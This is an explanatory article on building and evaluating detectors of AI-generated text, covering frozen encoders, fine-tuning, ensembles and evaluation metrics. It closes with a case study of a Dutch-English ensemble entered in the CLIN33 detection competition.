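# Ensemble detectors for AI-generated text: frozen encoders, newly trained layers, and consistency across conditions

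## How these detectors are built and scored

An AI-text detector takes a passage and returns a number for how likely it is that a language model wrote it. To build most published detectors, developers collect texts of known origin, label each one "human" or "AI", and train a model to separate the two. They usually start with a language model already trained on a large body of general text, because it has already learned a good deal about grammar, vocabulary and style.

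An ensemble detector combines several such models. Many ensembles also freeze some or all of the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that training on the detection task changes only new parts. Designers hope that a detector built this way will be more accurate on writing unlike its training examples.

### From a text to a score

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pre-trained language model, called the encoder, then turns the tokens into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026), a comparison of many kinds of detector, describes BERT as having 12 layers, 768 numbers for each token, about 110 million weights, and a limit of 512 tokens per text. Each layer updates every token's 768 numbers using information from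 the other tokens, so by the last layer the numbers for "bank" differ depending on whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

That still leaves one vector per token, and the detector needs one per text. BERT and its relatives place a special marker at the start of every text, and detectors usually take the marker's vector from the last layer as the summary of the whole. Models such as Llama process text from left to right, so a marker at the start would carry no information about what follows it. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, therefore take the vector of the last token. The detector in *SV-Detect* (2026) averages over all the tokens instead. (Engineers often reserve the word "encoder" for BERT's family, but a left-to-right model does the same job when a detector uses only its vectors.)

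The head is the newly trained layer that turns the vector into a score. In its simplest form it multiplies each of the 768 numbers *h* by a weight *w* of its own, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the detector gave to the right answer. A score of 0.95 is penalised by 0.05 if the text is AI-written and by 3.0 if a person wrote it. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty. A head of this kind on a fully frozen model is a linear probe, with 769 numbers to learn.

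Training that also updates the encoder's own weights is called fine-tuning. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every layer of RoBERTa, a better-trained successor to BERT, with only a linear head on top. On four benchmarks, this simple detector came close to or beat the more complex systems that the benchmarks' creators had proposed or recommended. If an ensemble can't beat it, the ensemble's extra parts are hard to justify.

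### Four meanings of "frozen"

In the strictest sense of "frozen", all the encoder's weights stay fixed and the developers train only a head. Quaremba and colleagues do this, as does *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026), which looks for the individual numbers in BERT's summary vector that the classification depends on. Any features in such a vector that separate human from AI text come from general pre-training. Developers can also compute each text's vector once, store it, and reuse it to train as many heads as they need.

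Other developers freeze only the lowest layers. They might freeze the first six of BERT's twelve layers and train the upper six along with the head. Those six layers hold more than 40 million weights, all of which can still change during training on the detection examples.

A third practice is to train an encoder on one detection dataset and then freeze it. In *CrisisFake*, a study of short posts about disasters, Zhou and Zhan (2026) froze the encoder of OSM-Det, an existing social media detector, and trained a new linear head on disaster posts. An encoder frozen at this stage keeps what it learned from the earlier dataset, including any quirks. Zhou and Zhan also use "frozen" for complete detectors that they ran without retraining, so readers need to check what the word means in each paper.

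Some ensembles pair this kind of already-trained encoder with a "fresh" one, which is a new copy of a published pre-trained model. The fresh encoder has been trained on language in general but not yet on detection, and its weights can still change.

Finally, a developer can freeze the whole base model and insert small trainable additions, called adapters, into its layers. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a table of weights *W* fixed and adds to it the product of two thin tables, *BA*. If *W* is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. If *B* is 768 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 768, together they have 12,288, or about 2% as many. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), a study of Chinese text, trained LoRA additions and a classification head together. Because the additions sit inside the layers, the vectors the model produces change during training even though the base weights are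 frozen.

### Ways of combining models

Joining vectors means laying them end to end. Two encoders that each output 768 numbers give one vector of 1,536, and a single head learns from it. With averaging, each encoder has its own head, and the ensemble's score is the mean of the heads' scores.

Quaremba and colleagues built both versions from one language model, using its layers as the ensemble members. One version trains a separate probe on each layer and averages the results. The other compresses each layer's vector from 4,096 numbers to 100, joins the compressed vectors, and trains a single probe on them. Averaging weights every layer equally, while the joined version can learn to weight some layers more than others and discount information that two layers repeat. The joined version also has more parameters to fit at once.

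In voting, each member labels the text and the ensemble uses the majority label, which discards the members' confidence scores. Suppose three detectors give a text 0.51, 0.52 and 0.02, where a score above 0.5 means AI-written. Voting labels the text AI-written by two to one, but the average is 0.35, so averaging labels it human-written. Papers sometimes call averaging "soft voting", so the two methods are easy to confuse.

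Stacking feeds the members' scores into a second model, which learns from labelled texts how much weight to give each member. The developer has to train this second model on texts that the members did not train on. Otherwise it learns to give the most weight to whichever member has best memorised its training set.

Shen and colleagues use an average whose weights vary from text to text. They combine their plain detector with a second one, which has a frozen base and LoRA additions and which they adjusted with ten human and ten AI texts from the new genre:

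combined score = w × plain score + (1 − w) × adapted score, where w = 2 × |plain score − 0.5|

If the plain detector gives 0.60, *w* is 0.2 and the adapted detector mostly determines the result. At 0.95, *w* is 0.9 and the adapted detector has little effect. This rule is an odd choice because the plain detector's main fault is misplaced confidence, as the figures on the next pages show. The team picked the rule because it scored best among those they tried.

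### Measuring one test

Suppose a detector scores 100 texts, of which AI wrote 40 and people wrote 60. The threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-written, is 0.5. The invented results are these:

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Human-written | 9 | 51 | 60 |

Precision is the share of AI labels that are correct, here 36 of 45, or 0.80. Recall is the share of AI texts that the detector identifies, here 36 of 40, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85. The false positive rate is the share of human texts wrongly labelled AI, here 9 of 60, or 15%. The false negative rate is the share of AI texts wrongly labelled human, here 4 of 40, or 10%.

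Suppose that at a threshold of 0.9, the detector catches only 28 AI texts but flags just one human text. The false positive rate drops from 15% to under 2%, but F1 also drops, from 0.85 to 0.81. A ranking by F1 would therefore favor the lower threshold, even though it wrongly flags nine human texts instead of one.

F1 also depends on the proportion of AI texts in the set. A detector that labels every text AI gets an F1 of 0.57 on this set, but would get 0.89 on a set with 80 AI texts and 20 human ones. For that reason, some researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 for "AI" and the F1 for "human".

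AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5. The 40 AI texts and 60 human texts form 2,400 AI-human pairs, and an AUROC of 0.95 means the AI text scores higher in 2,280 of them.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still misclassify many texts. Baidya and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on answers by people and by ChatGPT, then tested it on a different set of questions and answers, with AI text from another model. AUROC was 0.876, but only 57% of the verdicts were right. Human texts in the new set scored 0.85 on average. The AI texts mostly scored higher still, which kept AUROC high, but nearly all the texts scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a text AI. A higher threshold would have corrected many of those verdicts, but finding it requires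 labelled texts of the new kind, which a detector's user often does not have.

Official competitions report several measures. PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks in text forensics, lists F1, AUROC, the false positive and false negative rates, and C@1 in *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025). C@1 is a form of accuracy that gives partial credit for leaving hard cases undecided. Many researchers also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, commonly 1%. They set the threshold so that the detector flags one human text in a hundred, then measure the share of AI texts it catches.

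### Measuring many tests

A condition is a language, genre, generating model or type of rewrite on which a detector is tested. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) varies the prompt, the generating model and the dataset one at a time, so that a drop in accuracy can be traced to the one that changed. *Towards Explainable AI-Generated Text Detection Using Ensemble and Combined Model Training* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2023) reports its ensemble's results by genre and language. Text is out-of-distribution if its genre, language or generator was missing from the training data.

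Take an invented detector with these F1 scores in five genres:

| News | Essays | Reviews | Fiction | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The average is 0.84, and the worst condition is tweets, at 0.70. The spread is the standard deviation of the five scores, which is the square root of their average squared difference from 0.84. This gives 0.08. Some software divides the sum of squares by four instead of five, which gives 0.09. With so few conditions, the choice of formula can matter as much as a real difference between two detectors. A small spread alone doesn't make a detector good, since one that scores 0.70 in every genre has a spread of zero.

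The spread also depends on the measure, so a detector that looks fairly steady by AUROC can look erratic by recall at a low false-positive rate. Shen and colleagues trained their plain detector ten times on MAGE, a collection of texts in ten genres, each time leaving out one genre and testing on it. AUROC on the left-out genre ranged from 0.825 to 0.987, with a spread, calculated from their table, of 0.05. Recall at 1% false positives ranged from 0.27 to 0.87, with a spread of 0.16.

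Their combined detector did better on the stricter measure, recall at 1% false positives. Average recall rose from 0.59 to 0.69, recall in the worst condition rose from 0.27 to 0.42, and the spread shrank to 0.14. The team reports an improvement in all ten genres. This is true of AUROC, but recall fell from 0.66 to 0.64 on Reddit explanations. False positives are a larger problem. The plain detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts from left-out genres a score of 0.95 or more. Under the weighting rule, the combined score for these texts cannot fall below 0.855, whatever score the adapted detector gives them, so the combined detector would still flag all 3,019 at a threshold of 0.5. Its gain comes from reordering texts near the top of the scale, and users benefit only if they reset the threshold for each new genre.

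### Accuracy today, and the fall on unfamiliar text

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on English text written entirely by AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a prompt, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English human texts, and Gemini flagged one. The team left non-English text out of this false positive count because some of it might have been machine-translated. One co-author is from Pangram's maker and another is from Google DeepMind. Texts that put human ideas in AI wording were harder to detect. On a smaller sample, the leading general-purpose models recognised 77% to 81% of such texts, though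 some of these had undergone only very light edits.

Smaller trained detectors can score similarly high when the test data resembles their training data. In a 2025 competition that Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, several entries caught over 99% of AI texts at a 5% false positive rate, with every genre and generator in the test also present in the training data. Scores can fall sharply on unfamiliar data. Shen and colleagues trained their plain detector on academic peer reviews, where it caught 99.9% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, but it caught only 3.4% on MAGE. Scores can also vary widely by genre within a single benchmark. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026), average macro F1 on unfamiliar genres ranged from 43% to 81%.

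This probably happens because training rewards any difference between the human and AI texts, even one unrelated to authorship. If the AI answers in a dataset are longer than the human ones, a detector can separate them by length alone, so Baidya and colleagues matched the lengths before training. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches the same conclusion after examining which features led to individual classifications. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) also suspects overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets.

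Zhou and Zhan tested the explanation directly. On their disaster posts, the detectors they ran without retraining had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The new head on OSM-Det's frozen encoder reached 0.82, but part of that score may reflect surface differences between the human and AI posts. In telling original human posts from factual AI ones, the head scored 0.73, while a classifier using only seven surface features, such as hashtags, punctuation and length, scored 0.78. When Zhou and Zhan evened out the surface differences, the head's score fell to 0.59.

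## Why frozen layers and combined models might steady a detector

Designers freeze an encoder because training on a narrow set of labelled texts might spoil the features (properties of the input that the encoder's vector captures) it learned from a much wider set. They combine encoders because the errors of different models might cancel. Researchers have worked out both arguments in detail, though mostly on images. Both arguments also depend on conditions that a detector may not meet.

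### How fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for freezing the encoder. When fine-tuning begins, the weights of the new output layer, or head, are random or zero, so its first predictions are poor. Training corrects them by changing the head and the encoder together. The encoder's features change most for inputs similar to the training examples. The head's final weights fit these changed features, so it makes errors on inputs whose features have changed less.

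This invented example is based on the simplified model in their proof. Suppose an input has two properties, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 20x₁ + 20x₂. The pre-trained encoder computes one feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number *v*. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns *v* = 20/3. Its output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, which is correct for every input. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 raises *v* and the encoder's weight on x₁ together, until *v* is 4 and the weight is 5. (With very small training steps, the difference between their squares stays at its starting value, 9.) The weight on x₂ stays at 3 because x₂ is 0 in every training example, so the fine-tuned model outputs 20x₁ + 12x₂. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the fine-tuned model gives 12 instead of 20.

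Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For two-layer linear models, they proved that if the pre-trained features are good enough, fine-tuning from a random head keeps the out-of-distribution error above a fixed minimum throughout training, so stopping early can't bring it below that minimum. As the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, the probe's error becomes negligible compared with the fine-tuned model's. The proof assumes a large shift, meaning that the new data vary in ways the training data did not. On data like the training set, fine-tuning has the advantage because it can correct flaws in the features.

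The remedy is to train the head first, with the encoder frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, fine-tuning would start with *v* at 20/3 and the training error already at zero, so it would change nothing.

The team tested all three methods on image classifiers, with six training sets and ten shifted test sets. One classifier, for instance, learned from satellite images of North America and faced images of Africa and Europe. Average accuracies were as follows:

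| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning thus scored about 2 points higher than the probe on familiar data and about 7 points lower on unfamiliar data. Most of the 7-point gap comes from three of the ten test sets, where the probe led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven, the probe led by an average of only 1.2 points, and it lost on two of them, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers tried to copy the original data closely.

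The paper compares averages, but its figures also allow a rough check on steadiness, because one classifier, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, was evaluated on four shifted test sets. It scored 71.5%, 52.4%, 40.5% and 27.8% after fine-tuning, while the probe scored 69.7%, 70.6%, 46.4% and 45.7%. The standard deviation across the four sets is 16 points for fine-tuning and 12 for the probe, and the probe also raises the lowest accuracy from 28% to 46%. A detector's designer would want this pattern, but it rests on a single training run of each method.

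Kumar and colleagues also tested their two conditions. Fine-tuning beat the probe on shifted animal photos when the pre-trained encoder was weaker (71% to 66%), and also when the shift was very small (92.3% to 82.7% on CIFAR-10.1). Their direct measurement of distortion fits the theory only loosely. In the simplified model, fine-tuning doesn't move the features of inputs unrelated to the training data at all. In the experiment, it moved the features of unfamiliar images too, and those of familiar images only about 13% further.

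### What later work found

These results are from 2022 and concern images. Later work on language models supports training the head first more clearly than leaving the encoder frozen. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) tested RoBERTa on 13 text datasets. Training the head first beat ordinary fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar text and changed the features less. They attribute part of the effect to the size of the head's weights, which on one dataset grew from 0.95 to 24.8 while the encoder was frozen. A head with large weights turns a small change in the features into a large change in the score, so fine-tuning can fit the labels without moving the features far.

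Large head weights also make a model overconfident. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points with the head trained first and 53 with ordinary fine-tuning. Rescaling the scores with labelled examples cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points. In a two-class detector with a threshold of 0.5, this kind of rescaling would not change any verdicts.

Tomihari and Sato's analysis also suggests that LoRA affects the features in much the same way as full fine-tuning. A detector with a frozen base and LoRA layers therefore may not have the protection that a fully frozen encoder might give.

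Other experiments on text favor changing less of the model, though they don't show that all of it should be frozen. The method in *SAFT* (2024), which updates only a small part of a model's weights, beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data in all five language tasks tested, although full fine-tuning was usually best or second best on familiar data. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) shows that a model whose score drops less on unfamiliar questions isn't necessarily better. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on familiar questions than the best model that learned only from examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on unfamiliar ones.

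Some changes of text source are also too mild for the argument to apply. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) lists 14 pairs of training and shifted test sets where a fine-tuned model scored over 90% accuracy on the ordinary test and held up on the shifted one. AI-text detectors can face much larger shifts, as Shen and colleagues' detector did between peer reviews and MAGE.

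On images, at least one later result contradicts the original. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained classifiers on one kind of picture, such as sketches, and tested them on others. On the unfamiliar pictures, the linear probe was the worst of seven methods, at 61%, and full fine-tuning was the best, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had found the probe ahead by 79.7% to 55.5% on a smaller version of the same collection, DomainNet. The two teams used different pre-trained models and amounts of training data. Li and colleagues also used the highest out-of-distribution score each method reached during training, which a real user could not identify. But Kumar and colleagues' probe stayed ahead on average even when they gave fine-tuning the same advantage, so the pre-trained model or the amount of data is a more likely explanation.

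Text encoders also vary a good deal in the quality of their features. In *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026), a standard BERT model scored 53.9 on a set of text-comparison and search tasks after full fine-tuning, but 42.1 when frozen. CrossBERT, the paper's new encoder, scored 53.6 frozen. A designer who freezes an older encoder may therefore be preserving features that were inadequate from the start. On familiar data, the accuracy lost by freezing also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports that a linear probe reached 87.9% on film-review sentiment, compared with 94.2% for fine-tuning. On news topics the gap was smaller, at 91.1% and 92.9%. More elaborate classifiers on the same frozen encoder reached 95.3% on sentiment and 93.1% on news topics, so much of the loss came from the probe's simplicity.

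Freezing limits damage to the encoder, but even when the encoder's features are excellent, a new head can learn to rely on irrelevant ones. Kumar and colleagues' proof assumes that a single rule gives the right answer on both old and new data, and that the training labels follow it. In detection data, labels often also follow something irrelevant, such as length or hashtags. A frozen encoder may represent length well, and a new head can use it to classify text, as Zhou and Zhan's head probably did on the disaster posts. Tests of frozen models on AI text itself, such as Quaremba and colleagues', therefore matter more than the image results.

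### What averaging reduces

The argument for combining models starts with chance variation in training. If a developer trains the same detector twice, the two versions will usually score a text slightly differently, because training starts from random head weights and takes the examples in random order. Let *V* be the variance of that score, its average squared distance from its mean over many retrainings. Suppose an ensemble averages the scores of *M* models, each with variance *V*, and the scores of any two have correlation *r*. The models' chance errors are unrelated when *r* = 0 and rise and fall together when *r* = 1.

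The variance of a sum is the sum of the *M* variances plus a covariance of *rV* for each of the *M*(*M* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by *M* to get the average divides the variance by *M*²:

variance of the average = [*MV* + *M*(*M* − 1)*rV*] / *M*² = *V* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*M*)

With four models and a correlation of 0.5, this is *V* × (0.5 + 0.5/4), or 62.5% of the original variance, so the standard deviation falls by about a fifth. Ten models would leave 55% of the variance, and adding more could never bring it below 50%. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls this lower limit classical.

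Freezing the encoder can leave little of this variation for averaging to remove. A linear probe learns far fewer weights than a fine-tuned model, and training it on fixed vectors usually gives nearly the same result each time. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on satellite images, the margin of error over three runs was 3.5 points for fine-tuning and 0.0 for the probe.

More importantly, the formula describes how the score for one text varies across retrained versions of a detector. When designers advertise steadiness, they usually mean a small spread across languages or genres, and retraining noise is only a small part of that spread. If a detector scores 0.60 on tweets each time it is trained, averaging several versions would still give 0.60 and would not bring that score closer to its scores on other genres.

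Combining narrows the spread across conditions only if the members fail in different conditions. Take two invented detectors, and suppose for simplicity that the pair's accuracy in each genre is the average of its members' accuracies. (Real pairs can do better or worse than that.)

| | News | Essays | Tweets | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
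| Detector B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| A and B together | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.07 |

The spread halves and the worst score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. If B failed on tweets, as A does, instead of essays, the pair would score 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, the same as each member alone, and the spread would stay at 0.14.

The same algebra covers both cases if *r* is the correlation between the two detectors' accuracies across genres. In the table, *r* is −0.5, so averaging the pair leaves a quarter of the squared spread, or half the spread. When both detectors fail on tweets, *r* is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the spread. This correlation need not be related to the one between retraining errors. Two detectors can have unrelated training noise and still fail in the same genre, because the genre is hard or because the same training texts led to errors in both.

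*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures the two kinds of error separately, using rough numerical estimates rather than classification. Chance errors in repeated answers from one model were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of two different models on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. On two of the four question sets, averaging across 14 or 15 models did not reduce this shared error at all, whereas it would have reduced independent errors by a factor of nearly four.

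### Whether different models fail differently

Language models from different developers often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, about twice the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, which is a problem for ensembles built from the best models available. The measure doesn't apply directly to detectors, because with only two labels, two detectors that are both wrong always agree. The useful figure for detectors is how often they are wrong on the same text.

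Chen shows why that count should cover the whole ensemble. If every member gives the wrong answer, a vote between them must be wrong too. Averaging also fails in a two-class detector with a threshold of 0.5, because the average of several scores below 0.5 is also below 0.5. The share of texts on which all members fail therefore limits the accuracy of voting or averaging. This limit doesn't apply when the models' vectors are joined, because the ensemble then has only one head. Correlations between pairs of models are a poor guide to the limit. Sixty-seven language models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

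A majority vote can do worse than the best single model, even when at least one model is almost always right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes the gap to correlated errors. Weak models probably contributed too, since every vote counted equally.

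Disagreement between members guarantees that an ensemble's squared error is lower than the average of its members' squared errors. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the known identity that the ensemble's squared error equals that average minus the variance of the members' predictions. Suppose two detectors give an AI text, whose correct score is 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.49, which average 0.25. The ensemble's score is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance of the two scores. The ensemble's error is still far higher than the better detector's 0.01.

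Abe and colleagues then tested whether ensembles hold up better under a shift than single models that are equally accurate on familiar data, and found that on images they did not. Among single models, accuracy on familiar images closely predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and the same relationship held for ensembles of four models, even when the four had different architectures. An ensemble did improve on its own members under a shift, but so did a larger single model. To justify an ensemble detector, one would therefore need to show that it outperforms a single detector of equal accuracy on familiar text, which is much harder than outperforming its own members.

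More recent ensembles are designed to withstand shifts in the data. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) keeps one encoder but replaces its head with several, and penalises them during training for resembling one another. This is meant to improve accuracy on the group of examples where the model does worst, even when the groups are unlabelled. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, observe that standard ensembles reduce the randomness of single models but often fail outside the training distribution. They choose how to combine the members so that the result is less sensitive to changes in the data.

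The most encouraging result for frozen-and-trained pairs comes from a study of a different kind of pair. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) averaged the predictions of an ordinary model and a "robust" one, trained to rely less on misleading cues, sometimes by updating fewer weights. They first adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy on familiar data, because an overconfident model can dominate the average. Over eleven distribution shifts, the pair scored 74.5% on unfamiliar data, against 65.2% for the ordinary model and 72.3% for the robust one. On familiar data it scored 90.3%, also above both models.

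This explanation holds if the misleading cue stops carrying information, but it can fail if the cue reverses. Suppose AI texts in the training data were longer than human ones, and an ordinary detector learned to rely on length while a robust one relied on wording. The ensemble adds the two detectors' scores before they are converted to the range from 0 to 1, and a positive total means AI. If length carries no information in a new genre, the ordinary detector gives an AI text about 0, the robust one gives it +1, and the total of +1 is correct. If AI texts in the new genre are shorter than human ones, the ordinary detector might give −3, and the total of −2 is wrong. On three datasets with reversed cues of this kind, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its two members, so the robust model alone would have been more accurate.

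## The frozen-and-fresh ensemble in Dutch and English

Hadi Mohammadi, Anastasia Giachanou and Ayoub Bagheri of Utrecht University built a detector that combines six encoders. They trained three to detect AI text on one dataset and then froze them, and they trained three fresh copies of the same models on another dataset. They entered the detector in CLIN33, a 2023 competition on Dutch and English text, where it had the lowest average accuracy of the four entries in both languages. In Dutch, though, its accuracy varied less across genres than that of the other entries. The published scores show that this consistency depends on 100 poems that none of the four systems could classify.

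### How the ensemble is built

The design grew out of an entry to another 2023 competition. In *Towards Robust Online Sexism Detection*, the same three researchers joined the vectors of three multilingual encoders: a multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). Trained only on the competition's tweets, the model reached 61% accuracy. Its accuracy, precision and F1 exactly match those of a model that gives every tweet the more common label. Accuracy rose to 78% when the team added an outside dataset of 20,000 comments.

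The AI-text detector also uses an outside dataset, but stores what it learns from it in separate encoders. *The CLIN33 Shared Task on the Detection of Text* (Fivez, Daelemans and colleagues, 2024) includes the team's description of the procedure. The team first joined three encoders under one head and trained the whole model on AuTexTification, a collection of human and AI texts from an earlier competition. They then froze those encoders and placed three fresh ones beside them. Each of the six encoders turns a text into 768 numbers, so the joined vector has 4,608.

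A single dense layer, meaning one in which every input affects the output, turns this vector into a score. The layer is regularised, which means that training adds a charge for large weights to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

penalty = −log(probability given to the right label) + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₄₆₀₈²)

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose two encoders output the same useful number. A weight of 1 on one of them adds a penalty of λ, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same score with half the penalty. Training therefore spreads the weight over both, and the detector depends less on either one. With six related encoders, many of the 4,608 numbers probably overlap in this way.

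The design mainly joins vectors, though both of the team's descriptions also mention voting. *Explainability-Based Token Replacement on LLM-Generated Text* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and colleagues, 2025) presents the design as an algorithm with one joined vector, one dense layer and one threshold at 0.5. Voting is an option for versions with several final heads. Joining vectors also avoids the limit on voting that Chen describes.

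### What the frozen half can contribute

Kumar and colleagues' argument for freezing applies less well to this design than the name suggests. The Utrecht team froze three encoders only after fine-tuning them with a new head, when any distortion had already happened. The team then trained the fresh encoders together with another new head. Neither half therefore has the protection that Kumar and colleagues described, although freezing does prevent further distortion in the first three encoders.

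Its value therefore depends on what the encoders learned from AuTexTification. *Overview of AuTexTification at IberLEF 2023* (Sarvazyan, González and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset in English and Spanish, with no Dutch. The Utrecht team's 2025 paper reports using only the English training part, which contains 33,845 tweets, how-to articles and legal texts. BLOOM and GPT-3 models generated the AI half, in pieces of at most 20 tokens for tweets and 100 for the other genres. CLIN33's news articles and reviews are much longer, and most of its AI texts come from the newer ChatGPT and GPT-4. Tweets are the only genre in both datasets' training texts.

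Detectors trained on these texts have also transferred badly in a direct test. AuTexTification's organisers reserved news and reviews for the test set. Their baseline, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the English training part, reached a macro F1 of 0.57 on those two genres, where guessing gives 0.50. Logistic regression on counts of words and character sequences reached 0.66. On news, the average competition entry did worse than guessing. DeBERTa isn't one of Utrecht's three encoders, and the Utrecht head could give the frozen vectors little weight if they proved useless. But it would be surprising if encoders trained this way helped much in detecting AI-written news or reviews.

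The fresh half, by contrast, had relevant data but little of it. In the 2025 version, the team started from 2,400 CLIN33 texts and kept 10% for testing. They expanded the rest to 9,720 training examples by swapping in synonyms, deleting words, introducing misspellings, and translating texts into another language and back. This varies the wording, but the examples still come from about 2,160 originals, which is little data for three fresh encoders with hundreds of millions of weights between them. Back-translation may also blur the labels, because a back-translated human review contains machine-generated wording but presumably still counts as human in training.

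The team's text cleaning probably reduced accuracy too, because it removed details that two rival teams found useful. Before training, the team converted everything to lower case, removed punctuation and special characters, and reduced words to their base forms, so that "walked" became "walk". DetecTUM, a group from Munich, Leuven and Aalborg, found that human texts had more past-tense verbs and, especially in tweets and reviews, more punctuation other than quotation marks. Hans van Halteren of Radboud University found more hashtags and quotation marks in AI tweets, and more variation in sentence length in human news. Cleaning could help if such cues misled the detector in a new genre, but it also gives the encoders input unlike the ordinary sentences they were trained on.

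None of the team's experiments isolates the effect of freezing. The 2025 paper compares the ensemble with single encoders, but not with six trainable encoders or with the three fresh ones alone. The frozen half may therefore have little to do with how well the ensemble performs.

### The CLIN33 task

The CLIN33 organisers supplied no training set. Teams received a sample of texts resembling part of the test and could train on any existing dataset. They then submitted their finished systems, which the organisers ran on unseen texts. This is a harder and more realistic test than holding back a random tenth of one's own data.

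In each language, the test contained 400 news articles, 400 tweets, 400 product reviews and 100 poems. There were also 200 newspaper columns in Dutch and 80 in English. English had an extra category, labelled "open-source", with 50 news articles. Humans wrote half the texts in every category. In the open-source category, Vicuña-13B, a freely available model, wrote the other half. The development sample had no poems or columns. Teams knew that the test would include poems, but the columns were a "mystery genre" until after the competition.

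The genres also differ in how their texts were produced. For tweets, the model had to copy the spelling, punctuation and structure of a real tweet while changing its content. For reviews, it had to rewrite a real review in a human style and keep its oddities. The poetry prompts mostly gave only a form or a topic, such as an ode to a coffee machine. All the human columns in each language came from a single journalist, Koen Meulenaere in Dutch and Laura Kuenssberg in English, and the AI columns imitated that journalist. A score on Dutch columns therefore measures how well a detector separates one satirist from imitations of him, and might not hold for other columnists.

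Utrecht's three rivals took quite different approaches:

- DetecTUM measured 134 properties of each text, such as readability, vocabulary variety and grammatical structure, and trained one conventional classifier on them for both languages and all genres.
- The publisher Elsevier's team guessed the genre of a text and then passed it to a detector chosen for that genre.
- Van Halteren also guessed the genre, and combined word counts with 374 other measurements, many of them about how information is distributed through a text.

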